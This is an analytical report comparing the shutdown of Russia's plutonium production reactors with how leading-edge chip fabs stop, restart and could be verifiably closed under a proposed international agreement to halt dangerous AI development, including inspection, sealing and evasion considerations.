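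Progress on the coal plant was a better sign of whether ADE-2 would restart than the reactor's shutdown in summer 2009. An observer who saw only the shutdown might have thought it was permanent.

Russia stopped making weapon-grade plutonium when its last production reactor, ADE-2, shut down in 2010, but it was still separating plutonium from the reactor's used fuel almost two years later. Workers at Zheleznogorsk started reprocessing the final batch on 6 March 2012, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Russia to complete separation of weapon-grade plutonium* (2012).

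Rosatom is dismantling almost all of ADE-2's underground heat and power plant, including the steam generators and heat exchangers, as part of decommissioning the reactor, according to World Nuclear News' *Russia starts decommissioning plutonium-producing reactor*. Rosatom plans to preserve the reactor itself as a museum. It finished decommissioning AD and ADE-1 in 2023 by filling them with barrier material.

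### The plutonium made while the cities waited

In 1997 the two governments expected the PPRA to cover between 4.5 and 9 tonnes of new plutonium. After the conversion deadline was missed at the end of 2000, ADE-4 ran for another 7.3 years, ADE-5 for 7.4 and ADE-2 for 9.3, a total of 24 reactor-years.

The International Panel on Fissile Materials put the total since the mid-1990s at 18 tonnes, with 10 at Seversk and 8 at Zheleznogorsk. In *The History of Plutonium Production in Russia*, Diakov (2011) calculated about 15 tonnes from the reactors' power levels and operating dates. Kovchegin also gives 15 tonnes.

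The starting dates explain part of the difference. The panel counted from 1994, while Diakov's total for each site starts at the beginning of 1995. Kovchegin counted plutonium that Russia had separated since 1997, but this included material from fuel used since 1995, so his figure covers nearly the same plutonium as Diakov's. Diakov estimates that the three reactors made almost 1.2 tonnes in 1994. Adding all of that would raise his total to 16.3 tonnes, still 1.7 tonnes below the panel's.

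The rest of the gap comes from Zheleznogorsk. Diakov's estimate for Seversk is 10.7 tonnes, slightly above that of the International Panel on Fissile Materials, but his estimate for Zheleznogorsk is only 4.5 tonnes. ADE-2 would have needed to produce about 550 kilograms a year to make 8 tonnes between the start of 1994 and July 2008. Diakov estimates that it made 405 kilograms in a normal year before 1995 and less afterwards, when it ran at reduced power only to heat the city. The panel repeated the 18-tonne figure in April 2010, although ADE-2 had run for two more winters by then.

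Fifteen tonnes is therefore the better-supported total, although it depends on Diakov's assumptions about the reactors' power levels. He assumed that the two Seversk reactors ran at 75 percent of their earlier power from 1995, which is consistent with von Hippel and Bunn's report that the Russian regulator had limited the reactors to less than 80 percent.

If each reactor produced plutonium at a steady rate from January 1995 until it closed, Diakov's totals can be divided at the end of 2000:

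| Reactor | Total from 1995 to closure | Average per year | Made after 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADE-4 | 5.3 tonnes | 0.40 tonnes | 2.9 tonnes |
| ADE-5 | 5.4 tonnes | 0.40 tonnes | 3.0 tonnes |
| ADE-2 | 4.5 tonnes | 0.29 tonnes | 2.7 tonnes |
| All three | 15.2 tonnes | 1.09 tonnes | 8.6 tonnes |

The panel's 18 tonnes, divided in the same way, gives about 10 tonnes after 2000, and the US government's baseline of 0.4 tonnes per reactor per year gives 9.6. The reactors therefore made roughly 9 to 10 tonnes after the missed deadline, which is more than 1,000 of the IAEA's significant quantities. Running the Seversk reactors alternately in their last months would lower the total by less than 0.2 tonnes. Digges reported that the pair were still making about 1,000 kilograms a year at half power, but that figure matches Diakov's estimate of their full-power output before 1995.

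The reactors had made about 6.6 tonnes of plutonium by the end of 2000 according to Diakov's figures, or about 8 tonnes according to the panel's. Both estimates were within the range the White House forecast in 1997, Diakov's comfortably so. The forecast was therefore sound for the years it covered, and the excess came from the delay.

Meeting the deadline would not have prevented all of this production, because converted reactors could still have made up to 1.2 tonnes over the same 24 reactor-years.

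Russia's 2001 decree set closure dates of the end of 2005 for Seversk and the end of 2006 for Zheleznogorsk. Only about 2.9 of the 8.6 tonnes in the table date from after those dates. The other two-thirds came earlier, while the governments were still arranging the money and building the plants. The two governments first agreed to explore closing the reactors in December 1993. Construction at Seversk started 11 years later, in December 2004, and ADE-4 closed 40 months after that.

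The growing stockpile also needed guarding. Digges wrote that the storage sites had decrepit fences, and that in 2001 Bellona had found a hole in the fence around the Zheleznogorsk site with a well-worn footpath through it. According to Digges, other environmental groups later reported that the hole was still there. Bellona campaigns against nuclear hazards, but its claim about the hole was easy to check.

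Diakov writes that Russia included 9 tonnes of the plutonium made after September 1994 in the 34 tonnes it had promised to dispose of. Russia had promised not to use the other 6 tonnes or so in weapons, but it had no agreed plan to eliminate them, even before it suspended the disposition agreement in 2016.

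## What happens when a leading-edge fab stops, idles or restarts

The operators of ADE-2 could stop the reactor for a summer and restart it in the autumn. Chipmakers instead run a fab day and night for years, because even a short stop can ruin the wafers in production and recovery from a long one takes weeks.

No fab has closed under an arms-control agreement, so the evidence comes from accidents, business decisions and export controls. Much of it consists of statements by companies that wanted to reassure investors and customers, so the losses they admitted are more reliable than their claims of quick recovery.

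### What has to keep running

A speck of dust too small to see can ruin a chip, so fans push the cleanroom's air through filters around the clock. Cooling systems hold the temperature near the scanners to within a fraction of a degree, because small changes shift the pattern on the wafer. If the fans stop, particles settle on the machines, and staff must clean and test the room before production resumes.

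Fabs repeatedly rinse wafers in ultrapure water, which contains almost no salts, organic matter or bacteria. The water has to keep circulating because bacteria grow in it when it stands still. Many machines work under vacuum, so their pumps run constantly. Some use gases that are toxic or catch fire in air, and the fab must extract and neutralise these even in an emergency. Backup batteries and generators usually power the safety systems but not full production.

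An owner who wants to restart a fab quickly has to keep paying for power, water and staff while it makes nothing. Switching everything off saves that money but makes the restart slower and less certain.

Wafers inside a furnace or an etching machine when the power fails are usually lost. Many other wafers are at risk because some steps must follow each other within hours, before air reacts with the exposed surface. The machines drift out of calibration as they cool, so engineers have to run test wafers through each one. The yield, the share of chips that work, may still be lower afterwards because it depends on hundreds of settings that staff have tuned over months or years. The people who know those settings may leave during a long closure.

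### Four stoppages

In 2018 a fire cut the power to Samsung's memory plant at Pyeongtaek, South Korea, for 30 minutes. Samsung had to discard all the wafers on the production lines, at a cost of about 50 billion won ($45 million), according to the Korean business site KED Global. Trade reports at the time put the damage at 50,000 to 60,000 wafers.

The stoppage at Samsung's plant in Austin, Texas, in February 2021 is closer to a government-ordered closure. Kim (2021) reported in the Korea Times that the state ordered chipmakers to halt operations during a severe winter storm. Samsung had advance notice, and one of its officials told KED Global that week that the company had been able to prepare and suffered no significant damage. By April, however, Samsung reported that the stoppage had affected about 71,000 wafers and cost 300 to 400 billion won ($270 million to $360 million).

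Production at Samsung's Austin fab returned to 90 percent on 31 March. ChannelNews' *Texas Power and Water Outages Cost Samsung Over $347 Million* describes a four-week shutdown, while The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics' US Austin Plant Resumes Normal Operations After 6-Week Shutdown* gives six weeks. The longer figure probably includes the gradual recovery after the first machines restarted. Two Austin fabs owned by NXP, another chipmaker, were offline for nearly a month, so Samsung was not the only company to recover slowly.

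Advance notice gave Samsung time to shut down its machines in an orderly way, but the company still needed weeks to restore production. The Austin fab was also an easier case than a leading-edge fab would be. According to SamMobile, it made chips with 14nm to 65nm processes, which do not use EUV scanners.

The magnitude 7.2 earthquake of 3 April 2024 stopped leading-edge fabs, and TSMC moved workers out of some plants. Chen and Lin report that, according to TSMC, more than 70 percent of its equipment was working again within ten hours, and more than 80 percent at new fabs such as Fab 18, which makes 3nm and 5nm chips. All of TSMC's fabs were back to normal within three days, according to TrendForce's *TSMC to Recognize NTD 3 Billion Earthquake Loss* (2024). The loss was about NT$3 billion ($92 million) after insurance.

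TSMC said that the earthquake had caused no power cut, structural damage or harm to its EUV scanners. An unnamed source told DIGITIMES, however, that the 3nm fab in Tainan had broken beams and columns and that production lines there had halted. Some lines may well have stopped for longer than TSMC implied. But the company kept its revenue forecast for the year, which would have been difficult if its most advanced fab had faced a long closure.

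A weaker earthquake, of magnitude 6.4, cost TSMC more in January 2025. TSMC (2025) again reported no structural damage, and water and power were normal, but aftershocks continued through the Lunar New Year holiday and it had to scrap wafers. The company lost NT$5.3 billion after insurance, according to its annual report, nearly 80 percent more than in 2024. The scrapped wafers probably account for much of this loss, since the buildings and utilities were intact.

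TSMC recovered in days and Samsung's Austin plant in weeks, but TSMC's stoppages were much shorter and it never lost power. None of the four cases shows how a leading-edge fab would recover after a year with its machines switched off.

### Idling by choice

In August 2018 the chipmaker GlobalFoundries stopped developing its 7nm process shortly before production was due to begin. It had already started installing EUV scanners, but judged that too few customers would pay for the process. Its most advanced fab, in Malta, New York, kept making 14nm and 12nm chips. AMD, a major customer, moved its 7nm orders to TSMC.

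GlobalFoundries thus voluntarily did much of what a verified conversion would require. The fab stayed open without the newest process, so a plant can give up advanced chips without closing. But GlobalFoundries had never sold 7nm chips in volume, and a fab that already earned most of its income from an advanced process would lose far more by giving it up.

Owners also leave cleanrooms empty. SK Hynix has an empty one at its second plant in Dalian, China, and now wants to equip it. An empty cleanroom ties up relatively little money. Once machines are installed, they lose value quickly whether or not they are making chips, so the owner has a strong reason to keep them running or sell them.

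### How long before the first chips

Fabs seldom publish their cycle time, the period a wafer spends in production. Stare Into The Lights My Pretties' *Samsung Lost More than $268 Million During Power Shutdown in Texas*, a repost of a news report from 2021, gives 45 to 60 days for a batch of wafers. The most advanced chips take longer because they have more layers. Engineers commonly allow 1 to 1.5 days for each mask, and a leading-edge process uses roughly 80 to 90 masks. That gives

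80 × 1 day = 80 days, to 90 × 1.5 days = 135 days,

or about three to four and a half months. Testing the dies and packaging them with high-bandwidth memory might add another one or two months. A fab with its machines ready but no wafers in production would therefore need about 110 to 195 days to deliver its first accelerators.

A reactor with fuel in the core could supply the plutonium components for a bomb sooner, in one to three months. The table compares the two kinds of plant, using the illustrative reactor restart times from the earlier discussion of seals.

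| Condition of the plant | Reactor: time to the first bomb's worth of plutonium components | Fab: time to the first finished accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Paused | 1 to 3 months | 4 to 6 months |
| Shut, with equipment in place | 7 to 9 months | At least 5 months |
| Key equipment removed | Just over 2 years | Probably a year or more, if machines are available |

The five-month estimate in the second row adds the shortest production time to the six weeks that the Austin fab needed. A fab that had been cold for years would probably take longer. The last estimate for fabs is based on TSMC's second plant in Arizona, where the company expects roughly a year between the first equipment deliveries and volume production. An operator that had to order new EUV scanners would wait longer.

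A paused fab gives more warning than a paused reactor, provided it contains no unfinished wafers. If the owner has stored nearly complete wafers, the first chips could appear within weeks of a restart. Inspectors would need to know what was in the plant when it stopped and whether new wafers had entered since.

The quantity of unfinished wafers can be very large. At a steady rate it equals the number of wafers started each month multiplied by the cycle time in months. TSMC's reported plan for 90,000 wafers a month at 2nm implies

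90,000 × 2.7 to 4.5 months ≈ 240,000 to 405,000 wafers

in production at any moment. If a tenth of them carried accelerators, at up to 65 large dies per wafer, they would yield about 1.6 to 2.6 million dies, less the defective ones.

An agreement that banned new wafer starts but let the fab finish existing work would thus allow several more months of output. Reprocessing at Zheleznogorsk likewise continued long after ADE-2 had closed. An order to stop everything at once would destroy many of the unfinished wafers and impose a larger loss on the owner.

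### Dependence on suppliers

A fab contains hundreds of machines from companies in several countries, and it needs spare parts, chemicals and software updates for all of them. The EUV scanner is the hardest to replace because only ASML makes it. Inside the scanner, a laser hits tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin every second to produce extreme ultraviolet light. Air would absorb this light, so mirrors in a vacuum direct it to the wafer. Tin gradually dirties the mirror nearest the source, so the fab has to clean or replace it. The droplet generator also wears out.

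ASML's own engineers do much of the maintenance at customers' fabs. Its main suppliers are just as specialised. Two German companies, Zeiss and Trumpf, make the mirrors and the lasers respectively. Wccftech's *TSMC Keeps 2024 Revenue Guidance Unchanged After Taiwan Earthquake* cites industry insiders who said lithography machines took longer to recalibrate after the earthquake than other equipment because chipmakers had to work with the suppliers. This is second-hand evidence, but it suggests that outside help matters even when the machines are undamaged.

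The scanner also depends on other near-monopolies. Tokyo Electron makes almost all the machines that coat wafers for EUV exposure and develop them afterwards. Another Japanese company, Lasertec, makes the only machines that inspect patterned EUV masks with EUV light. If all these companies withdrew their parts and engineers, a leading-edge fab could keep running at first by using its stock of spares and moving parts between scanners, but output would fall as machines failed. No public case shows how many months the fab could continue.

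Other machines have more substitutes, although changing supplier is slow. Gulf Times reports that Samsung and SK Hynix began testing etching machines from the Chinese company AMEC about two years ago for possible use in their Chinese fabs, and have still not decided whether to use them more widely. Etching is very important in these plants because they make NAND, the memory that keeps data when the power is off, and the machines have to cut deep, narrow holes through hundreds of layers of memory cells.

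### The licensed fabs in China

The United States has tried to use this dependence to hold working fabs at their existing capacity and technology. In 2022 it restricted sales of advanced chipmaking equipment to China but made exceptions for some foreign-owned fabs there. The Validated End-User programme let their owners import most American equipment without individual licences. In August 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers American export controls, announced the end of these exceptions in *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025). It intended to license equipment for operating existing fabs but not for expanding their capacity or upgrading their technology.

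The change applied to Samsung's and SK Hynix's Chinese operations, including the Dalian plant that SK Hynix had bought from Intel. TSMC also lost the exemption for its Nanjing fab, which makes 16nm and older chips and brought in about 2.4 percent of the company's revenue in 2024, according to heise online's *Fab in China*. None of these fabs makes leading-edge processors, and the Korean-owned ones make memory.

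Production continued after the exemptions expired. At the end of December 2025, the US government granted Samsung and SK Hynix licences for 2026, according to The Star's *US approves Samsung, SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026* (2025). *US grants annual approval to TSMC for chipmaking tool exports to China* (Jin and Lee, 2025) reported a similar licence for TSMC in Nanjing. The licences limit quantities and last one year, so the owners must negotiate again each autumn.

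Both Korean companies have nevertheless continued to upgrade. In October 2026 they confirmed to Reuters that they were moving their Chinese plants to more advanced NAND in close consultation with Washington (Kwon, 2026, *삼성전자·SK하이닉스, 中 공장서 첨단 낸드 생산 추진*). Samsung is moving its Xi'an plant from about 200 layers to 286, and SK Hynix plans to move its Dalian plant from 192 layers to 240 or more. Unnamed sources told Reuters that SK Hynix already had approval to make chips with up to 240 layers.

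That approval, if the sources are right, is hard to reconcile with a policy of no upgrades. The US government may have made an exception, or it may consider 240 layers part of the plant's existing level. Reuters could not establish how much of the necessary equipment the government had licensed. Without seeing the licences, outsiders cannot tell whether the companies are exceeding the limit or the government has changed it.

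Some of the improvement began before the annual licences. Samsung and SK Hynix invested a combined 1.5 trillion won (about $1 billion) in their Chinese fabs in 2025, according to TechNode's *Samsung and SK Hynix accelerate expansion in China* (2026). TrendForce relays Korean reports that SK Hynix sent equipment from its Korean plants to China and upgraded its memory process at Wuxi. The exemptions lasted until the end of 2025, so this spending is not evidence of a breach. But the threat of tighter controls may have encouraged companies to upgrade sooner. TrendForce (2026) cites this explanation for Samsung's faster move to new NAND.

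Samsung told Reuters that it was neither expanding capacity at Xi'an nor building a new fab. That could be true of the number of wafers but misleading about how much memory they hold. According to *三星西安V9闪存月产能拟一年扩至5万片，中国NAND格局生变* (2026), which draws on the Korean press, Samsung is converting 20 to 30 percent of the older lines in its second Xi'an plant to the 286-layer process. The older chips have about 128 layers. If storage grows in proportion to layers, 10,000 wafers from the converted lines would hold as much data as about 22,000 old ones.

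The same reports describe a new plating line in an empty part of the cleanroom, with equipment due around February 2027. Engineers from Samsung's Korean plants are on their way to help, according to the reports. Samsung plans to raise output of the new chips from about 10,000 to 50,000 wafers a month by November 2027. Reuters' sources gave lower targets of 5,000 wafers a month in December 2026 and 40,000 a year later. Either way, the plant's production of its most advanced memory would grow at least fivefold in about a year.

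The disagreement at Dalian is over what counts as expansion. SK Hynix argues that it would only be putting machines into an existing empty cleanroom (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion*). American officials seem to regard this as an expansion or an upgrade. SK Hynix's American subsidiary, Solidigm, met the Commerce Department nearly ten times between late August and early November, according to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, would not change his position, though the department never formally refused the licence.

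SK Hynix wanted the extra income from Dalian to help pay for a $45 billion memory complex in New York State. Solidigm dropped that plan in early December 2026, when the department had still not granted the additional licences, according to China Money Network's *SK Hynix Drops $45 Billion New York Chip Factory Plans* (2026). A slowdown in the NAND market also contributed to the decision. Washington kept its limit even though this contributed to the loss of a large domestic investment, which is good evidence that it took the limit seriously.

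Zhao had reported in August, in *三星、SK海力士加码中国NAND产能，西安、大连工厂投资明年前陆续落地*, that SK Hynix was already buying equipment for the second Dalian plant, with a target of about 30,000 wafers a month. That equipment may not have needed a new American licence, so the empty room does not prove that all work there has stopped.

Equipment controls have so far worked better at stopping owners from filling empty cleanrooms than at stopping them from improving existing lines. Filling a cleanroom takes many shipments of new machines, which an exporting government can refuse. An upgrade may need only a few new machines, and the owner can supply the rest from existing equipment and its engineers' experience. The American limit would have been easier to apply if it had specified wafers per month and the most advanced permitted process for each fab. Leading-edge processor fabs need EUV scanners, so they should be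 easier to hold back than these memory plants.

The licences also left a competitor free to grow. Kwon reports that the Chinese company YMTC raised its share of China's NAND market from 28 percent in 2025 to 38.5 percent in the second quarter of 2026, while Samsung's fell from 36 to 33.5 percent and SK Hynix's from 20 to 17 percent. Export controls also restrict YMTC's access to equipment, but it does not need an American licence to keep operating, and it already makes small quantities of 294-layer chips. Samsung and SK Hynix therefore have a growing commercial reason to press for exceptions each time their licences are up for renewal.

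## Proposals for verifying that a fab is closed

No government has ever closed a fab to prove to another government that it had stopped making chips. The proposals for verifying such a closure are desk studies. They are good evidence of which checks specialists think are possible, but their feasibility ratings are opinions. Four of the main papers come from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, who argue that governments should be able to halt dangerous AI development, so agreement among those four is not independent confirmation.

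### What the proposals say about fabs

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates the readiness of verified fab shutdowns as "high", meaning there are no technological hurdles. It gives the same rating to detecting the construction of new fabs. It rates inspecting working fabs and controlling chipmaking equipment as only "medium", meaning they would take significant effort to implement.

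The paper builds on that judgement with a plan for a worldwide moratorium on producing new AI chips, and argues that rival states could verify it independently "with ease". But it describes the verification method in a single line, as satellite imagery, electricity monitoring and similar checks. It also calls its ratings preliminary.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more optimistic about inspections. They consider it highly feasible, within a year, to inspect fabs, monitor them continuously, and use intelligence work to look for unregistered ones. They rate the feasibility of tracking materials and equipment as medium, with a timeline of one to three years. These ratings assume worldwide political will comparable to that in the US after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Scher and Thiergart call such assumptions very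 optimistic and have low confidence in most of their estimates.

Scher co-wrote both papers, but they rate fab inspections differently, probably because they use different scales. The 2025 paper rates a measure lower if it takes more practical effort, while the 2024 paper assumes that willing governments would make that effort.

The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would keep most fabs open. An international technical body would track every AI chip from the fab to a declared data centre, and production would stop at any plant where tracking was not feasible. The draft covers closure in one sentence, under which the technical body would oversee the decommissioning or repurposing of a monitored plant, and monitoring would end once the body was satisfied. The PPRA similarly allowed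 inspections of a reactor to end after thorough dismantling.

The draft leaves the monitoring methods to an unwritten annex. Its commentary considers banning all new AI chips if tracking fails, but notes that inspectors would still have to confirm that fabs had closed or were making only non-AI chips.

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, give more detail on what an inspector would look for. EUV scanners show what kind of chips a plant can make, and the plant's floor area and number of lithography machines limit how many it can make. They expect evasion to take the form of hidden manufacturing capacity.

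A rough calculation shows how much one hidden scanner could matter. Suppose it exposes 150 wafers an hour, runs 80 percent of the time, and each wafer needs 20 EUV exposures. It could then support

150 × 24 × 30 × 0.8 ÷ 20 ≈ 4,300 wafers a month.

At up to 65 large dies per wafer, one scanner and its supporting machines could make up to about 280,000 accelerator dies a month, including defective ones. An inspector who missed that scanner could therefore miss the production of a great deal of AI hardware.

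The most recent comparison, *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), sorts the measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements. Six would track chip production, but only three include fab inspections and only two include export controls on fab equipment. The comparison has no separate category for closing a fab. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that governments could halt production if tracking failed, because so few plants are involved. However, they do not address how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, which is the main difficulty in verifying a closure.

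### A closure procedure

None of these papers describes the whole process of verifying that a fab is closed, from the first declaration to the last visit. The procedure below combines the measures they propose with those used at the reactors.

| Step | Basis | Evasion it stops | Evasion it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare sites and machines | Published proposals | Quietly keeping a known plant or scanner in use | Leaving a plant or scanner off the list |
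| Inspect everything once, as a baseline | Published proposals | False counts | Moving machines out before the count |
| Finish or destroy wafers in production | Inferred from a treaty rule for finished chips | A quick restart from part-finished wafers | Shipping dies out beforehand |
| Disable or remove scanners | Inferred, mainly from reactor dismantling | A restart within weeks | Making less advanced chips on older scanners |
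| Seal power and gas lines | Reactor case | A restart that leaves no trace | Using portable generators and gas cylinders |
| Install remote sensors | Published proposals, written for AI chips | A restart just after a visit | Faking or interrupting the signal |
| Visit regularly and at short notice | Published proposals and reactor case | Tampering with seals and sensors | Production at another site |

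For the declaration, Scher and Thiergart propose a register of production facilities. To cover a closure, the register would also need to list major spare parts and the serial number of every lithography machine. ASML has delivered only a few hundred EUV scanners, so inspectors could try to account for every one, whereas monitors of the Russian plutonium had to rely on measuring random samples. A government that distrusts ASML's delivery records could compare them with customs data, another source that Wasil and colleagues recommend.

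During the baseline inspection, the team would match the serial numbers to the declaration and record where each machine stands. They would also need to see the storerooms, because spare parts could later be used to restart a disabled scanner. A delay between the declaration and the inspection would help an owner who wanted to cheat. The draft treaty gives governments 120 days to declare and gather their large groups of AI chips. In the same period, a fab owner could dispose of many wafers but would find it much harder to move a scanner unnoticed.

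The wafers in production need their own rule, because inspectors cannot treat even a few leftover carriers as harmless. A standard carrier holds 25 wafers and is light enough to lift by hand, yet it could contain more than 1,600 large dies. The draft treaty would require monitoring for any group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators. Even if half the dies in one carrier were defective, the working half could supply about 50 times that limit once packaged with memory.

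The treaty counts broken or surplus AI chips as working chips until inspectors certify their destruction, and the same rule would suit unfinished wafers. Inspectors could compare the fab's production records with the wafer carriers on site and watch workers crush the wafers. Letting the owner finish the wafers would require months of the same checks as a working fab.

A scanner could be disabled with a software lock or by removing parts. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, says in *Building the Pause Button* that EUV scanners already have remote kill-switches, mainly in case of an invasion of Taiwan. Such a lock could stop production quickly, but whoever controls it can lift it, and an inspector cannot check it by sight as they could check that a scanner had been removed. Inspectors could instead take away parts that only ASML or its suppliers can replace, such as the mirror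 nearest the light source. The scanner would then stay disabled as long as the owner had no hidden spares.

Every advanced fab also uses older deep-ultraviolet scanners, which would still work if only the EUV scanners were disabled. SMIC makes its 7nm-class chips without EUV by exposing the finest layers several times on these older scanners. A TSMC fab could not switch to that method quickly, but inspectors would still have to seal or remove its older scanners. The draft treaty's definition of advanced chips starts at the 28nm generation, so it also covers fabs that have no EUV scanners.

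The seals would do the same job as those under the PPRA. They could usefully go on the switchgear that feeds the production machines and on the pipes that carry hydrogen to the EUV scanners, which use it to keep tin off their mirrors. The owner would first have to purge the toxic gases. Fire alarms and gas extraction would need power until then, so engineers might have to separate the safety circuits from the rest before anyone could seal the power supply.

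Remote sensors would cover the time between visits. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a nuclear verification system that uses cameras and laser scanners to form a virtual boundary around guarded items. It recommends safeguards against faked video, and treats remote checks as a supplement to visits because they are less robust. The same system could monitor disabled lithography scanners or a room of crated parts. The IAEA already operates more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites, according to figures quoted by Scher and colleagues.

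Electricity monitoring is weaker than the "high" rating for fab closure suggests if the owner keeps the cleanroom ready. According to VerWey, a leading-edge fab uses as much power as 50,000 American homes, which is a steady load of about 60 megawatts. Fans, chillers and pumps may account for half of that. Running a twentieth of the production machines would add only about 1.5 megawatts to the idle load, and a hot week could raise the cooling load by as much. A fab that normally starts 20,000 wafers a month could start 1,000 a month this way, enough for up to 65,000 large dies.

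The meter becomes much more informative once the owner switches off the cleanroom, because the load should then fall close to zero and even a small restart would stand out. But an owner who hopes to reopen soon will want to keep its air system running. Negotiators would have to settle early whether the cleanroom stays on, because that determines how much inspectors can prove with the cheaper sensors.

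Inspectors have to be able to visit at short notice, or the owner can prepare for each visit. The draft treaty's executive council would approve such "challenge inspections". Its first members would be the United States and China, and it would take proactive decisions by consensus, so either country could apparently block an inspection of its own fab. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the draft models this measure, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. But no government requested one in the convention's first 25 years, so the voting rule may matter less than governments' willingness to request inspections.

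Most of the plants are in Taiwan, which could not join a treaty as easily as a recognised state. Scher and colleagues suggest following the precedent of Taiwan's nuclear safeguards. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts IAEA inspections under an agreement with the agency and the United States.

### Sealing or removing the scanners

The formula for reading reactor seals also applies to a fab if finished accelerators replace bomb components. The table uses restart and production times estimated from the stoppages at Austin and from TSMC's plans in Arizona, and allows 30 days for a response.

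| Condition of the fab | Time to first accelerators | Longest gap between visits |
|---|---|---|
| Part-finished wafers in storage | A few weeks | Almost none |
| Scanners sealed in place, no wafers | At least 5 months | About 4 months |
| Scanners removed | Probably a year or more | About 11 months |

Nearly all of this warning time comes from the restart and the months a wafer spends in production. Once finished wafers come out, the number of chips grows very fast. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) says that training a frontier model takes 10,000 or 100,000 accelerators. A fab that completes 20,000 wafers a month could make 100,000 large dies in two or three days if none were defective.

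Scher and Thiergart estimate that fewer than 20 plants make cutting-edge AI chips. If all of them were sealed, inspectors visiting each one every four months would make about 60 visits a year, while the New START treaty allowed each side 18. Removing the scanners would cut the number to about 20. If governments responded more slowly and needed 90 days to act, inspectors would have to visit a sealed fab every two months but an emptied one only about every nine months.

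Removed scanners could be sent to a fab outside the agreement or stored near the closed fab for later use. Inspectors would need to follow them to an agreed store, seal them there and check them as they would have checked the fab. Storing them in another country would give more protection, because the owner would need that country's consent, as well as new transport, to get them back. The draft treaty already covers part of this by requiring its executive council to approve unanimously any transfer of AI chipmaking equipment, even between members.

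Destroying the scanners would give the longest warning of a restart, because the owner would have to wait for ASML to build replacements, and ASML makes only a few dozen EUV scanners a year. But each costs well over $100 million, and a government that regards the closure as temporary will not want to destroy them. Sealing is therefore better for a pause of months, and removal for a closure meant to last years. The main risk is that a pause keeps being extended while the fab stays sealed and close to a restart. Temporary arrangements also lasted longer than planned for the three reactors in Siberia, which kept running past several agreed shutdown dates.

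### Finding a fab that no one declared

Every step so far depends on knowing where the fabs are. A hidden fab with one EUV scanner, at the output calculated earlier, would draw about 13 megawatts if it used as much power per wafer as the 60-megawatt example. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites reliably identify data centres above about 10 megawatts, chiefly by their cooling equipment. In the test they rely on, a classifier found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. The test included no fabs, so it shows only that an analyst would probably notice an industrial building of this size, not that the analyst could tell what it makes.

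Power records would not reliably reveal a working fab, because its steady, round-the-clock load resembles that of smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines. Koopmanschap and Barten cite 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts. An owner could also put a small fab inside a larger plant whose load would mask it.

Deliveries are harder to disguise. A fab needs large volumes of very pure nitrogen, usually from a plant on or near the site, as well as speciality gases, light-sensitive coatings and blank wafers. Few companies make these products at the purity that advanced chips require. A sudden rise in orders from a customer with no clear need for them would justify an inspection. A hidden fab could still avoid notice by splitting its orders among front companies, or by getting surplus materials from the owner of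 a legal older fab who had ordered too much on purpose.

A fab's machines are the best evidence of whether it is closed. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a fab for frontier AI chips is currently too large and complex to build covertly. Scher and Thiergart also think this would be very difficult, and suggest that rewarding and protecting whistleblowers may be enough to detect an attempt. They estimate that only hundreds to thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI development, chip design or chip production. If many of them changed jobs and disappeared from public view, that would be a warning. A blog post titled *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*, which calls for governments to close the fabs, accepts that closing them might mean surveillance of former industry workers.

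In China, fabs spread despite controls on equipment. Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024) reported in *Fab Whack-A-Mole* that Chinese companies were evading American sanctions, and described a network of fabs around Huawei. Private analysts could identify the network, so these fabs were not hidden the way an underground reactor is. The harder task seems to have been proving who would use the equipment. A closure agreement would face the same problem if it banned only some owners or products, but would largely avoid it if it required every advanced fab to close.

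A small hidden reactor and a small hidden fab would give off similar amounts of heat. A 25-megawatt reactor, about the size of North Korea's at Yongbyon, could make 8 kilograms of plutonium in a year of continuous operation. The one-scanner fab would release about half as much heat while making up to 280,000 large dies a month. The difference is larger when heat is measured against output. Making 100,000 dies would take about 140 megawatt-days of electricity if none were defective, roughly a sixtieth of the heat released in making 8 kilograms of plutonium.

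Reactors have also stayed hidden. In 2007 Israel bombed a plain building in the Syrian desert that the IAEA later judged was very likely a reactor. It had not started up, so there was no heat for a satellite to detect. Once a production reactor is running, its operator has to reprocess the fuel to extract plutonium, which releases krypton-85, a radioactive gas that instruments can detect far downwind. A secret fab would release fluorinated gases, but legal fabs and other factories release them too, so they are a much weaker clue.

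A leading-edge fab is easier to find than a plutonium production reactor, mainly because its owner has to buy lithography scanners from ASML. A country with uranium and graphite can build a simple production reactor largely by itself, as the Soviet Union did in the 1940s. Detecting a fab therefore depends on ASML's monopoly at least as much as on satellites, and records of ASML's shipments would not help against a country that had learned to make its own scanners.

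Barnett recommends keeping chipmaking equipment out of states that are unlikely to accept verification, which would help preserve this advantage. He thinks a new way of making AI chips without today's huge fabs is unlikely in the near term, because new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature. A slower threat is that AI developers learn to do more with fewer or less advanced chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect covert fabs to become feasible as the computing power needed for dangerous AI falls. They add that small hidden data centres would become impossible to find before then, so the fabs would not be the first part of the system to fail.

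### Confirming closure without learning the process

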